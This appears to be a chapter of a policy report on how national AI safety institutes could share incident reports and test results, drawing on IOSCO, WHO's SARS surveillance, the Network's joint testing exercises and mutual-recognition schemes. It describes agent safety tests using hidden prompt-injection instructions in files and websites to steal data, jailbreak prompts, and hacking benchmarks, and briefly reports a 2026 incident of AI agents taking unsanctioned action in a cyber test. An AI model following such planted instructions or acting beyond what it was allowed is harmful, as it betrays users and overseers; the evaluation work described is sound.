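Signatories to IOSCO's memorandum use a standard form to request evidence from each other, and the memorandum limits how they may use it. A signatory cannot refuse a request merely because the suspected conduct is legal in its own country. If a signatory stops cooperating, others can complain, and IOSCO can eventually end that signatory's participation.

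IOSCO's memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 130 by the end of 2024. Regulators exchanged information 56 times in 2003 and 5,532 times in 2021 (IOSCO 2022), and IOSCO counted 6,359 exchanges in 2024. Some of this growth reflects wider membership, which raised the number of possible pairs of regulators from 28 to 8,385. The counts also don't measure whether the answers were useful.

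A 2020 study attached to *Outsourcing and third-party relationships* (Silvers, 2021), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, provides better evidence on whether the memorandum led to more enforcement. The study covered 1,652 foreign companies on American stock markets between 1995 and 2010. It counted how often the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action against these companies or people connected with them for offences such as insider trading and false accounts.

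Because countries applied to join in different years, Silvers could compare companies whose home regulators had applied with companies whose regulators had not. The SEC took action in 0.63% of company-years (one company observed for one year) before the home regulator applied and 1.92% afterwards. When Silvers adjusted for factors such as company size and past lawsuits, the odds of enforcement were 2.79 times as high after the regulator applied. Adjusting further for differences between countries and years reduced the figure to 2.18.

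The lower estimate is more convincing because enforcement was also rising for other reasons. The United States had tightened its company laws in 2002, and the SEC had received more money. Even so, the study cannot completely rule out other explanations, and it rests on only 173 enforcement actions. Silvers argues that the timing of applications was largely unrelated to the companies because it depended on international politics and slow changes to secrecy laws. The study also found that trading costs fell for shares listed abroad once both countries' regulators had joined, which supports the view that cooperation had real effects.

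AI institutes could copy the screening, the standard request form and the limits on use. An institute requesting information from another might name the model, explain why it needs the information, and list the people who would see it. Sharing information this way is safer than sending every result to every member.

The institutes could not copy IOSCO's whole system, because securities regulators can compel banks and brokers to supply evidence. Nine of the Network's ten members would fail an equivalent test of their power over developers. An AI version should focus on whether an applicant can protect information. It could cover secure storage, staff vetting, freedom of information laws, and any contracts that prevent the applicant from replying to requests. As with IOSCO's separate list, institutes that failed could be told clearly what they needed to change.

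IOSCO members also faced strong pressure to sign the memorandum, although it was voluntary. In 2005 IOSCO gave them five years to sign or risk losing their voting rights. The International Monetary Fund considers participation when it assesses a country's financial system. The Network has no comparable penalty, so its best incentive would probably be access to information that members cannot get elsewhere.

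More demanding terms may also reduce participation. In 2017 IOSCO introduced an enhanced memorandum that requires signatories to have additional investigative powers. By the end of 2024 only 32 jurisdictions had applied to sign it.

### Outbreak reports and SARS

The IOSCO memorandum works when a regulator knows what to ask for. In public health, the more urgent problem is often that nobody abroad knows an outbreak has started. Governments may hesitate to report one because other countries could restrict travel and trade.

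In 1997 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a system to learn of disease outbreaks without depending on governments to report them first. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes how staff collected reports from newspapers, charities, email groups and official sources. A Canadian system called the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) searched about 600 sources for these reports. If a report seemed internationally important, WHO's regional staff asked the country's health authorities to confirm it.

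Each week, WHO emailed a restricted list of outbreaks, including some unconfirmed ones, to about 800 health officials and organisations that needed the information. Its public website listed only outbreaks that the authorities had confirmed.

Between July 1997 and July 1999, WHO circulated 246 outbreak reports on the restricted list, 71% of which had first come from unofficial sources. Only two could not later be substantiated. WHO typically listed a report three days after receiving it, but the first report typically arrived 18 days after an outbreak had begun.

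Later figures confirm that unofficial sources found many outbreaks. GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between 1998 and 2001, according to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. The evidence that unofficial sources were faster than governments is weaker. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* found that unofficial sources told the public about outbreaks an average of 10 days earlier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

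The system faced a much harder test with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal lung disease. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004) gives the sequence of events. In late November 2002, GPHIN found media reports of an influenza outbreak in China. On 5 and 11 December, WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information. The detailed reply it received on 12 December described a normal influenza season and reassured WHO.

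Investigators later concluded that influenza and SARS outbreaks had probably occurred in Guangdong Province at the same time. The December reply contained laboratory results on influenza and did not reveal the other disease. On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infectious disease that had reportedly killed more than 100 people. The next day, China officially reported 300 cases and 5 deaths. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, almost four months after the earliest known cases.

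Laboratories and doctors in WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which links research institutes, health agencies and other partners, then shared findings almost immediately. WHO declared the SARS outbreak contained on 5 July. By then it had reached 27 countries, and the final toll was 916 deaths among 8,422 cases, according to *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*.

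SARS therefore only partly supports the use of unofficial reports. They led WHO to ask questions within weeks, but WHO could not tell that the answers were about the wrong disease. They were more effective in February, when reports were already circulating and officials would have gained less by staying silent. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that WHO's access to such sources gave governments less reason to hide outbreaks.

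Governments later gave this informal practice a legal basis. In May 2003 WHO's member states endorsed the way it had gathered information about SARS. As *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO’s Western Pacific Region* explains, the revised International Health Regulations of 2005 require countries to notify WHO of potential international emergencies and give WHO the formal power to ask them to verify unofficial reports. WHO had begun making such requests eight years earlier.

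### An early-warning channel for AI

An AI coordinator could begin in the same way, without waiting for a treaty. It could collect reports of serious incidents from researchers, journalists, companies and the public, then ask the institute in the developer's home country to check them. In 2023 the OECD launched a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents, so the coordinator would not have to build its own search system.

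The participants would first have to agree on what an incident is. Thurnherr suggests several questions, such as how much damage an incident must involve and what it means for an AI system to cause it. The British institute's 2026 incident, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action during a cyber test, would count under a definition based on loss of control but perhaps not under one based on financial damage. Without a common definition, a country with strict reporting rules could look more dangerous than one that ignored most incidents.

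The Paris Declaration's signatories supported common classifications and prompt reporting of AI incidents, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But incident reporting is not one of the four areas of work in the Network's mission statement, and a report made to the AI Office may not reach Kenya or South Korea.

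WHO's restricted list is a good model for connecting the institutes. The coordinator could send members a brief notice within a day or two, mark it as unconfirmed, and update it when the home institute replied. Technical details that could help an attacker would stay with the developer and the few institutes that needed them. Other members could ask for more through an IOSCO-style request.

The public version needs a different rule. WHO waited for official confirmation, which let a reluctant government delay publication. After a fixed period, an AI coordinator could instead publish that it had asked about an incident and received no answer. It should still withhold technical details until the developer has fixed the weakness, because attackers also read public warnings.

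This channel would miss some serious cases. Hospitals notice sick patients, but a model can behave dangerously inside a company without anyone outside knowing. Unofficial reports would then depend on employees willing to speak. The December 2002 reply also suggests that a coordinator should ask which tests an institute ran and what they could have missed. An institute might honestly report that a model had failed a cyber test when the incident involved a different ability.

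False alarms are another danger. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* warns that rumours of disease can divert resources and lead to unjustified sanctions. A false report about an AI model could similarly drive away a developer's customers or prompt a foreign government to block the developer's products.

The revised health regulations are meant to make honest reporting less damaging to a country by requiring other countries to use control measures no stricter than necessary. Governments could make a similar promise about AI incidents, for instance by agreeing not to ban a model while its developer is cooperating and the risk is under control. Companies would then have less to lose by reporting early.

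## Shared evaluations

An institute that receives a test result from abroad has to decide whether to trust it. The most direct check is to repeat the test and compare the results. Members of the Network have done this, at least in part, in three joint testing exercises, which they ran to learn how to test rather than to judge particular models. The lessons about method have lasted better than the scores, which are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced the ones tested.

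| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); Britain (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); Britain (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four models, unnamed in the report |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Agents handling fraud and private data, hacking |
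| Languages | 14, on one of the three tests | 10 for harmful requests | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that they used three public benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for comparing models. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to catch models that make things up. MMMLU tests general knowledge in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to separate the best models, but this did not matter because the exercise was a rehearsal.

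On the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the American score was 96.4% and Singapore's was 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences between their scores to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. A model can solve a problem and still get no marks if it runs out of tokens before giving the answer, or if the software does not recognise the answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's was 94.8%.

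The reading test produced a larger gap, even though no team made a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, which raised the score to 82.7. The British score better reflects how the model performs for someone who makes little effort, while the American score is a better measure of what it can do with careful prompting. The institutes found that a range of scores across different levels of effort described the model better than any single score.

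Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written its examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to design fairer tests, and their next exercise drew on speakers from across the Network.

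### Ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

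Singapore ran all the tests on its Moonshot software. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and speakers of each language then checked its decisions. Where a speaker disagreed with the model, the speaker's decision counted. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with almost the same settings, to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

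On average, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Responses in other languages were usually somewhat less safe than in English, and protection was weakest against attempts to trick the model. On privacy prompts, however, the English score was about 8 percentage points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other.

The judge disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15%). This happened most often when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice, then suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human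 annotator rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the test.

Translation also caused problems. Canada's annotators translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts about misuse no longer made sense under Canadian law. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose law and customs apply before translating a question about crime. Most languages also had few annotators, and the published results come from a single run in each language.

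Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the British institute tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark, in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a French test, giving it ten attempts at each task and prompt. Members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used Britain's Inspect software to study the logs, so they spent much less time reconciling methods than they had during the pilot.

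### Testing AI agents

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the members moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call it the Network's largest in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Nine members took part, but the United States did not.

In Singapore's part of the exercise, agents worked with simulated tools that imitated actions such as sending an email or transferring money. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with fraud. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or website the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data. A third set involved innocent requests that an agent could handle badly, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. Each agent faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and human annotators and two AI judges graded its conduct.

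One agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. These figures are hard to interpret because a pass meant different things in different tasks. For example, an agent passed if it refused to help with fraud but failed if it refused a harmless request. The French institute therefore recommended a separate score for each type of situation.

An agent could also appear safe because it was incompetent. In tests involving private data, the weaker agent's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's annotators suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since it often failed to operate the translated tools. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

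The judges had more trouble with agents than with chatbots. One disagreed with human annotators in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

The British, Australian and EU institutes ran the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the EU office's part in this. The three institutes agreed on a standard setup, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then varied one setting at a time:

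- **Tokens:** Doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model reached the original limit in 81% of its failures on Cybench, but mostly because it kept repeating itself.
- **Temperature:** This setting controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on a set of 79 easier tasks by about 39%. The other model barely changed. (The report's closing summary swaps the two.)
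- **Attempts:** Five attempts at each task gave a noticeably steadier score than one, but ten were little better than five.
- **Prompts and tools:** Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference overall, partly because the agents found other ways to do the same thing.

Not all of these results apply to newer models. The two models in the exercise stopped benefiting from extra tokens before 1 million, whereas Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million in April 2026. The advice to find the point where extra tokens stop helping is still sound, but evaluators have to find it again for each generation of models.

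Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent had to download an online file that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. Seah and colleagues think that a stronger model could probably have worked around many of these faults, so a weak model's score partly measures its ability to handle faulty tests.

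### No fourth exercise yet

The Network does not seem to have published another joint exercise since July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later exercise as of October 2026 in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* The AI Security Institute's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul covers guidance and future work on agents, but no joint test.

Smaller groups have continued to work together. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in 2026. That October, 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first technical workshop, where they compared ways of testing models in different languages and cultures. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the institutes announced no plans for joint work.

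The Network's written guidance includes the lessons from the exercises. The July 2026 best practice document recommends that evaluators record the kinds of detail that the pilot found could change a score. It also includes the pilot's suggestion of preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their methods and objectives before they collect any data.

### Who ran the tests?

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise, as part of a study mainly about African evaluation projects. This produced 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third. The table gives their totals. An institute counts as a designer if it led all or part of an exercise, or contributed something new, such as tasks or scoring methods.

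| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises designed | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Republic of Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. In the second exercise, Kenya checked and analysed responses in Kiswahili, and in the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Canada is a wealthy country with a well-funded institute, so money alone cannot explain who ran the tests.

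Adan and colleagues also point out that in the third exercise the AI judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member, and its one African member did not run the tests. Speakers of these languages, who were best placed to notice bad scoring, had the least control over the scoring tools.

The records cannot show that this lack of control caused the bad scoring. The second exercise gives some reason to doubt it, because the judge did worst in Japanese even though Japan was one of the leaders. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement above 5%. A simpler explanation for the later results may be that models were trained on less text in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili than in English or French, although this does not explain the Japanese result.

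Adan and colleagues note other limits too. The pilot report names only the three lead institutes, so the other seven may have done work that it doesn't mention. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully, so "none recorded" doesn't prove that an institute ran nothing. The documents also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and could not, or agreed to specialise in languages. The difference matters to a coordinator because an institute that lacked computers or access needs help, while one that chose to specialise does not.

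### When do two results agree?

The institutes compared their pilot scores mostly by discussion. Measurement laboratories have long had to check whether their results agree, so they have a more formal method called proficiency testing. An organiser gives many laboratories the same thing to measure, such as the amount of lead in a water sample, and compares each result with a reference value.

Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories that take part in such schemes, describes several ways to score the results. One of them, the Eₙ score, is common in comparisons between calibration laboratories. It divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty. AI models have no reference value, since nobody knows a model's true ability, but two institutes can use the same formula to compare their results with each other:

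**E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)**

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their uncertainties. Each U is twice the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary by chance. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The two results count as agreeing if E is between −1 and 1. Even if both institutes are measuring the same thing correctly, about one comparison in twenty will fall outside this range by chance.

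Suppose one institute tests a model on 200 questions and gets 62%, while another uses 400 different questions of the same kind and gets 54%. The first standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or 3.4 percentage points, so U₁ is about 6.9 points. The same calculation gives a U₂ of about 5 points. The combined uncertainty is √(6.9² + 5²), or about 8.5 points. The scores differ by 8 points, so E is 8/8.5, or about 0.94, and the results agree. The next table repeats the calculation with larger tests.

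| Questions at each institute | U₁ | U₂ | Combined uncertainty | E for scores of 62% and 54% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 | 6.9 points | 5.0 points | 8.5 points | 0.94 | Agree |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 3.1 points | 3.2 points | 4.4 points | 1.8 | Disagree |

The same 8-point gap counts as agreement with the small tests but not with the large ones, so agreement means only that chance could explain the gap. An institute can almost always pass by using very few questions, because its uncertainty will be huge. A coordinator that used this score would also need to set a maximum uncertainty, or careless evaluators would find it easiest to agree.

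The formula also assumes that the two samples are independent, which is often untrue in AI testing. In the pilot, all three institutes used the same public benchmarks. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all the scores together, so chance explains less of any gap that remains.

For example, suppose two institutes give a model the same 200 questions and again get 62% and 54%. The formula gives an E of about 0.81, which is a comfortable pass. But suppose the two sets of answers differ on only 16 questions, and the answers recorded by the first institute are correct on all 16. Chance would rarely produce such a one-sided pattern, and a calculation based on the question-by-question differences gives about 2.1 on the same scale, which is a clear failure. Institutes that share questions should therefore compare individual answers as well as totals.

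Repeated attempts at the same tasks can also make a result look more precise than it is. Ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks produce 400 results, but those results are not independent. If a model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the nine extra attempts at each task add no information about how it would do on new tasks. With a success rate of 10%, the standard error would then be about 4.7 percentage points, not the 1.5 points the formula gives for 400 questions.

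In the pilot, Britain and the United States published margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points for the reading test. If these are single standard errors, the gap of 9.4 points gives an E of about 9.4, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. For the corrected maths scores, with margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, E is about 1, which is borderline. Because both teams used the same questions, a small difference in method may have remained after the debugging.

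### Why evaluators disagree

When a comparison fails, the institutes still have to find out why. The table separates four causes that need different responses.

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A model solves a task in some attempts and fails it in others | The gap tends to shrink with more questions or attempts | Run larger tests and publish the uncertainty |
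| Settings | Different token limits in the maths test | The gap disappears when both institutes use the same setup | Compare code and logs, then correct or explain the setup |
| Elicitation | More carefully written prompts in the reading test | The score rises with the effort spent on prompts | Publish results for basic and high effort |
| Changed model | A developer updates a model but keeps its name | An old setup gives a new score | Record the exact version, host and date |

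Chance can strongly affect whether an agent completes a task. In the third exercise, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 easier hacking tasks, and the other did so on 39. With a single run, evaluators would have recorded many of these tasks as simply solved or unsolved. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not remove it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains in its guidance that the way a hosting company groups requests from different users can still change the output.

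Some differences in settings affect how evaluators count successes rather than how the model behaves. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a set on any one attempt, and two institutes each give it ten attempts per task. One institute reports the average success rate, which is about 30%. The other counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it reports about 97%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Both figures are correct. The average suits a company that wants to know how reliable the model is, while the higher figure suits a security agency that worries about an attacker who can keep trying.

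Graders can also give different scores to identical transcripts. In evaluations of agents, two AI judges from different companies might disagree about many cases, as both judges in the third exercise disagreed with humans. Institutes can check for this by exchanging a few hundred transcripts and grading each other's.

Unlike a faulty setting, a difference in elicitation may not need correcting, because either score may be right depending on the purpose of the test. If the institutes decide on that purpose only after seeing the results, each can choose the score that suits its government.

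Changes to a model are hardest to detect when developers or hosting companies control the version. An institute can check for changes by repeating a small, secret set of questions every few weeks with exactly the same setup. If the score moves by more than chance would explain, the model or its host has probably changed. One advantage of testing open models is that an institute can keep its own copy. If the developer of a closed model withdraws the old version, nobody can repeat the test.

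Two institutes could find the cause of a gap in their scores more quickly by exchanging setups. If Britain's setup gives 62% in both London and Singapore, while Singapore's gives 54% in both places, the setup explains the gap. If the scores instead differ by institute, regardless of setup, the institutes should look at the hosting company, the hardware or the model version. The comparison takes four runs, two of which the institutes have already done.

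### Sharing the work or repeating it

When the Network began, its members hoped to "minimize duplication of resources", according to NIST's fact sheet. Sharing work made sense in the exercises because no single institute had fluent speakers of all the languages, and translating thousands of prompts separately would have wasted money. A common tool for reading logs also made it easier for institutes with small teams to contribute.

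Some duplication is useful. The institutes found the fault in Singapore's maths score only because three of them had run the same test with different setups. If Singapore had run it for everyone, the Network might have published 89.9%, and nobody would have had a reason to look for a mistake. In the second exercise, the members agreed on prompts and software for the cybersecurity tests at the start, which made the exercise more efficient but less likely to expose a mistake in either.

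Suppose one test setup in ten contains a serious hidden fault. If a single institute runs a test for the whole Network, there is a 10% chance that all ten members will rely on a faulty result. If two institutes build separate setups, the chance that both are faulty is only 1%. The chance that exactly one is faulty is 18%, and the two scores will then often differ enough to reveal the problem. This protection depends on the setups being independent. Two institutes that use the same code and the same faulty questions will get the same wrong answer, and the E score will show excellent agreement.

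It is probably best for members to pool the parts that cost most, such as translations, test questions and expert knowledge, and for a second institute to repeat the parts most likely to go wrong by running a sample of the questions with software it has set up itself. With two independent samples of 200 questions each and scores near 50%, a gap of 10 percentage points would be borderline statistically significant. For a 5-point gap, each institute would need about 800 questions. Comparing answers to the same questions usually requires fewer, but it will not reveal flaws in the questions themselves.

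If the institutes exchange scores before both have finished, the second may look harder for mistakes when its score differs from the first than when the two match. Once both have finished, they can compare logs and publish the original and corrected scores, as Singapore did in the pilot.

Repeating a test independently is not always practical. A company may give an institute only a few days with an unreleased model, and running a long cyber test in full can be expensive. Test questions about biological weapons are too dangerous to give to all ten members. In these cases, a second institute could repeat a small part of the test or check the first institute's transcripts. Checking transcripts would catch grading mistakes and broken tools, but it would not show how the model would have performed with better prompts.

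## Mutual recognition in other fields

When repeating a foreign test is impractical, governments can instead agree to mutual recognition, in which each party accepts the others' test results or certificates. They have long done this for goods such as telephones, pesticides and medicines. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 such agreements but found that governments rarely report how well the agreements work.

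### Data, certificates and decisions

Suppose a Norwegian laboratory tests a new weedkiller on fish. If Japan accepts the data, its regulator uses the laboratory's measurements but decides for itself whether the product is safe enough to sell. If Japan accepts a certificate, it also accepts a Norwegian body's judgment that the weedkiller meets a stated standard. If Japan accepts Norway's decision, Japanese shops can sell the weedkiller because Norwegian shops can, even if Japan's own rules are stricter.

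Accepting another country's decisions requires the most trust and is rare. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two arrangements in which countries generally accept each other's rules for goods, one inside the EU and the other between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually close economic ties and some shared political institutions. Even Australia and New Zealand permanently exempt agricultural chemicals, so neither would have to accept the other's decision about a weedkiller.

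Most agreements are more modest. A European laboratory might test a telephone against American rules, and the United States would admit it without a second test, but the manufacturer still has to satisfy two sets of rules. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, differences between rules cause most of the cost of technical trade barriers, which helps explain why studies find only modest trade gains from these agreements.

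### The parts of an arrangement

The table lists what countries need before they can safely rely on each other's tests.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test standard | Makes results comparable | OECD countries use the same written methods to test chemicals |
| Proof of competence | Shows that a laboratory can do the work | An accreditor examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and records |
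| Peer assessment | Shows that those who check laboratories are strict enough | Foreign officials watch a national inspector at work |
| Defined scope | Limits recognition to areas where trust exists | American and European regulators leave vaccines out of their arrangement on medicine factories |
| Right to refuse | Protects a country in unusual cases | Either side can still inspect a factory itself |
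| Suspension | Protects the others when standards slip | The United States and the EU can suspend a testing body from their 1998 agreement |

Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authorised body that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a stated kind of test. The accreditor must also be trusted, because a lenient one could approve bad laboratories. Peer assessment addresses this problem without a higher authority by having accreditors or government agencies inspect each other. However, an assessor has a reason to be lenient if it expects the body it is inspecting to inspect it later.

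The right to refuse a result also needs limits, because a country that can reject any result without giving a reason has promised very little. Countries still need some right to refuse, since without it they may have to admit products they believe are dangerous.

### Certificates for secure IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking the security of products that governments buy, such as firewalls and smart cards. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States began combining their national criteria in 1993 and agreed to recognise each other's certificates in 1998. A broader Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement followed in May 2000, and more than 30 countries have since joined. The arrangement is not legally binding, and its members agree not to enforce it in court.

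A company that wants a certificate first lists its product's security functions and the threats they should resist. A licensed laboratory checks these claims, and a national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Before a country's certificates gain recognition, experts from other members watch its certification body handle a real evaluation. They are supposed to return at least every five years.

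Countries can also join without issuing certificates. Cyprus did so in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Britain stopped issuing its own in 2019 but still accepts those of other members.

Certificates traditionally carried an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. At EAL2, evaluators study the basic design, test the main functions and look for weaknesses that an attacker with limited skill could exploit. At EAL4, they also examine some of the source code and consider a somewhat stronger attacker. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate based on requirements for offices whose users were not hostile, so the certificate offered little assurance against determined hackers.

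Under the 2000 arrangement, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. But companies chose which claims to have tested, so two firewalls certified at the same level could have faced different tests. Laboratories also varied. *Programming the Evaluation Robot*, a 2012 blog post by the testing company atsec, argued that the arrangement's managers had "utterly failed" to set a common and sufficiently high standard, and that some nations no longer trusted others' certificates at the higher levels.

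The CCRA Management Committee accepted that evaluations needed to be more comparable. In September 2012 it agreed to rely more on "protection profiles" written jointly by governments, manufacturers and laboratories. Each profile sets out the security requirements for one type of product. A profile for disk encryption, for instance, can specify how the product must protect its keys and how a laboratory should check this. All the members supported the idea, but two objected to limiting recognition to EAL2 for products without a joint profile, according to the *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012).

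The revised arrangement of September 2014 still limits recognition. Members recognise certificates that follow a joint profile exactly, but other product certificates only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's IT security agency. Certificates issued before the change kept their recognition.

The revision sensibly limited recognition to what members could check with some consistency. The drawback was that if a manufacturer paid for a deeper evaluation, other countries no longer had to recognise the extra work. Slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart card conference, described the plan as a "retreat to EAL2".

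The replacement also arrived slowly. Almost a year after the 2012 decision, atsec (2013) counted 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website, and none was one of the new joint profiles, which first appeared in early 2015. atsec also complained that the arrangement did not specify how competent laboratories and national certification bodies had to be, or set out detailed procedures for supervising them. The company earns money from evaluations, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the members' own decision to narrow recognition supports its main point.

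Mutual recognition can work at higher assurance levels, as it has for smart cards. The cards are small, relatively few companies make them, and European manufacturers, laboratories and governments had spent years agreeing on how to rate attacks. A separate European agreement therefore continued to recognise smart card certificates above EAL4. Since February 2025 the EU has had its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, this time under a binding regulation.

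### Test data on chemicals

The OECD's system for chemicals, Mutual Acceptance of Data, has a much firmer legal basis than the Common Criteria. It rests on OECD Council decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. The Council adopted the main one in 1981. If a laboratory tests a chemical by OECD methods and follows the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, regulators in the other member countries must accept the data when they assess the chemical's safety. The OECD has no court to enforce this, but a regulator that demanded a repeat test would break its government's commitment.

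Good Laboratory Practice grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had invented some of its results. Its rules require laboratories to write a plan before each study, put one person in charge, have separate staff check the work, and keep the original records. Government inspectors visit the laboratories and trace figures in finished reports back to those records.

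The OECD Council set out binding rules for these inspections in 1989, eight years after the decision on data. Teams from other countries evaluate each national inspection programme roughly once a decade. In 1997 the Council opened the system to non-members on the same terms, and seven have joined, including Brazil, India and Singapore.

Countries accept only each other's data. Two governments can read the same pesticide study and reach opposite decisions, because one has more vulnerable wildlife or is less willing to take risks. This probably made the system easier to agree to, since no regulator had to give up its power to ban a product.

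The potential savings are large because testing is expensive. The OECD puts the cost of testing one new pesticide ingredient for health and environmental effects at about €21.5 million. *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimated total savings for governments and industry at more than €309 million a year. According to the OECD's summary of the report, this figure covers its entire Environment, Health and Safety Programme, which also helps governments share the work of assessing chemicals, although some OECD material credits the whole sum to Mutual Acceptance of Data. The estimate was 75% higher than in the previous report, in 2010, which put net savings at €177 million a year.

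The estimate depends on assumptions about what would happen without the programme. For example, the OECD assumed that companies would have to repeat 30% of their tests on industrial chemicals. If the true share were 15%, the savings from avoiding those tests would be half as large. The OECD also made the estimate itself, so it is best to treat the total as rough.

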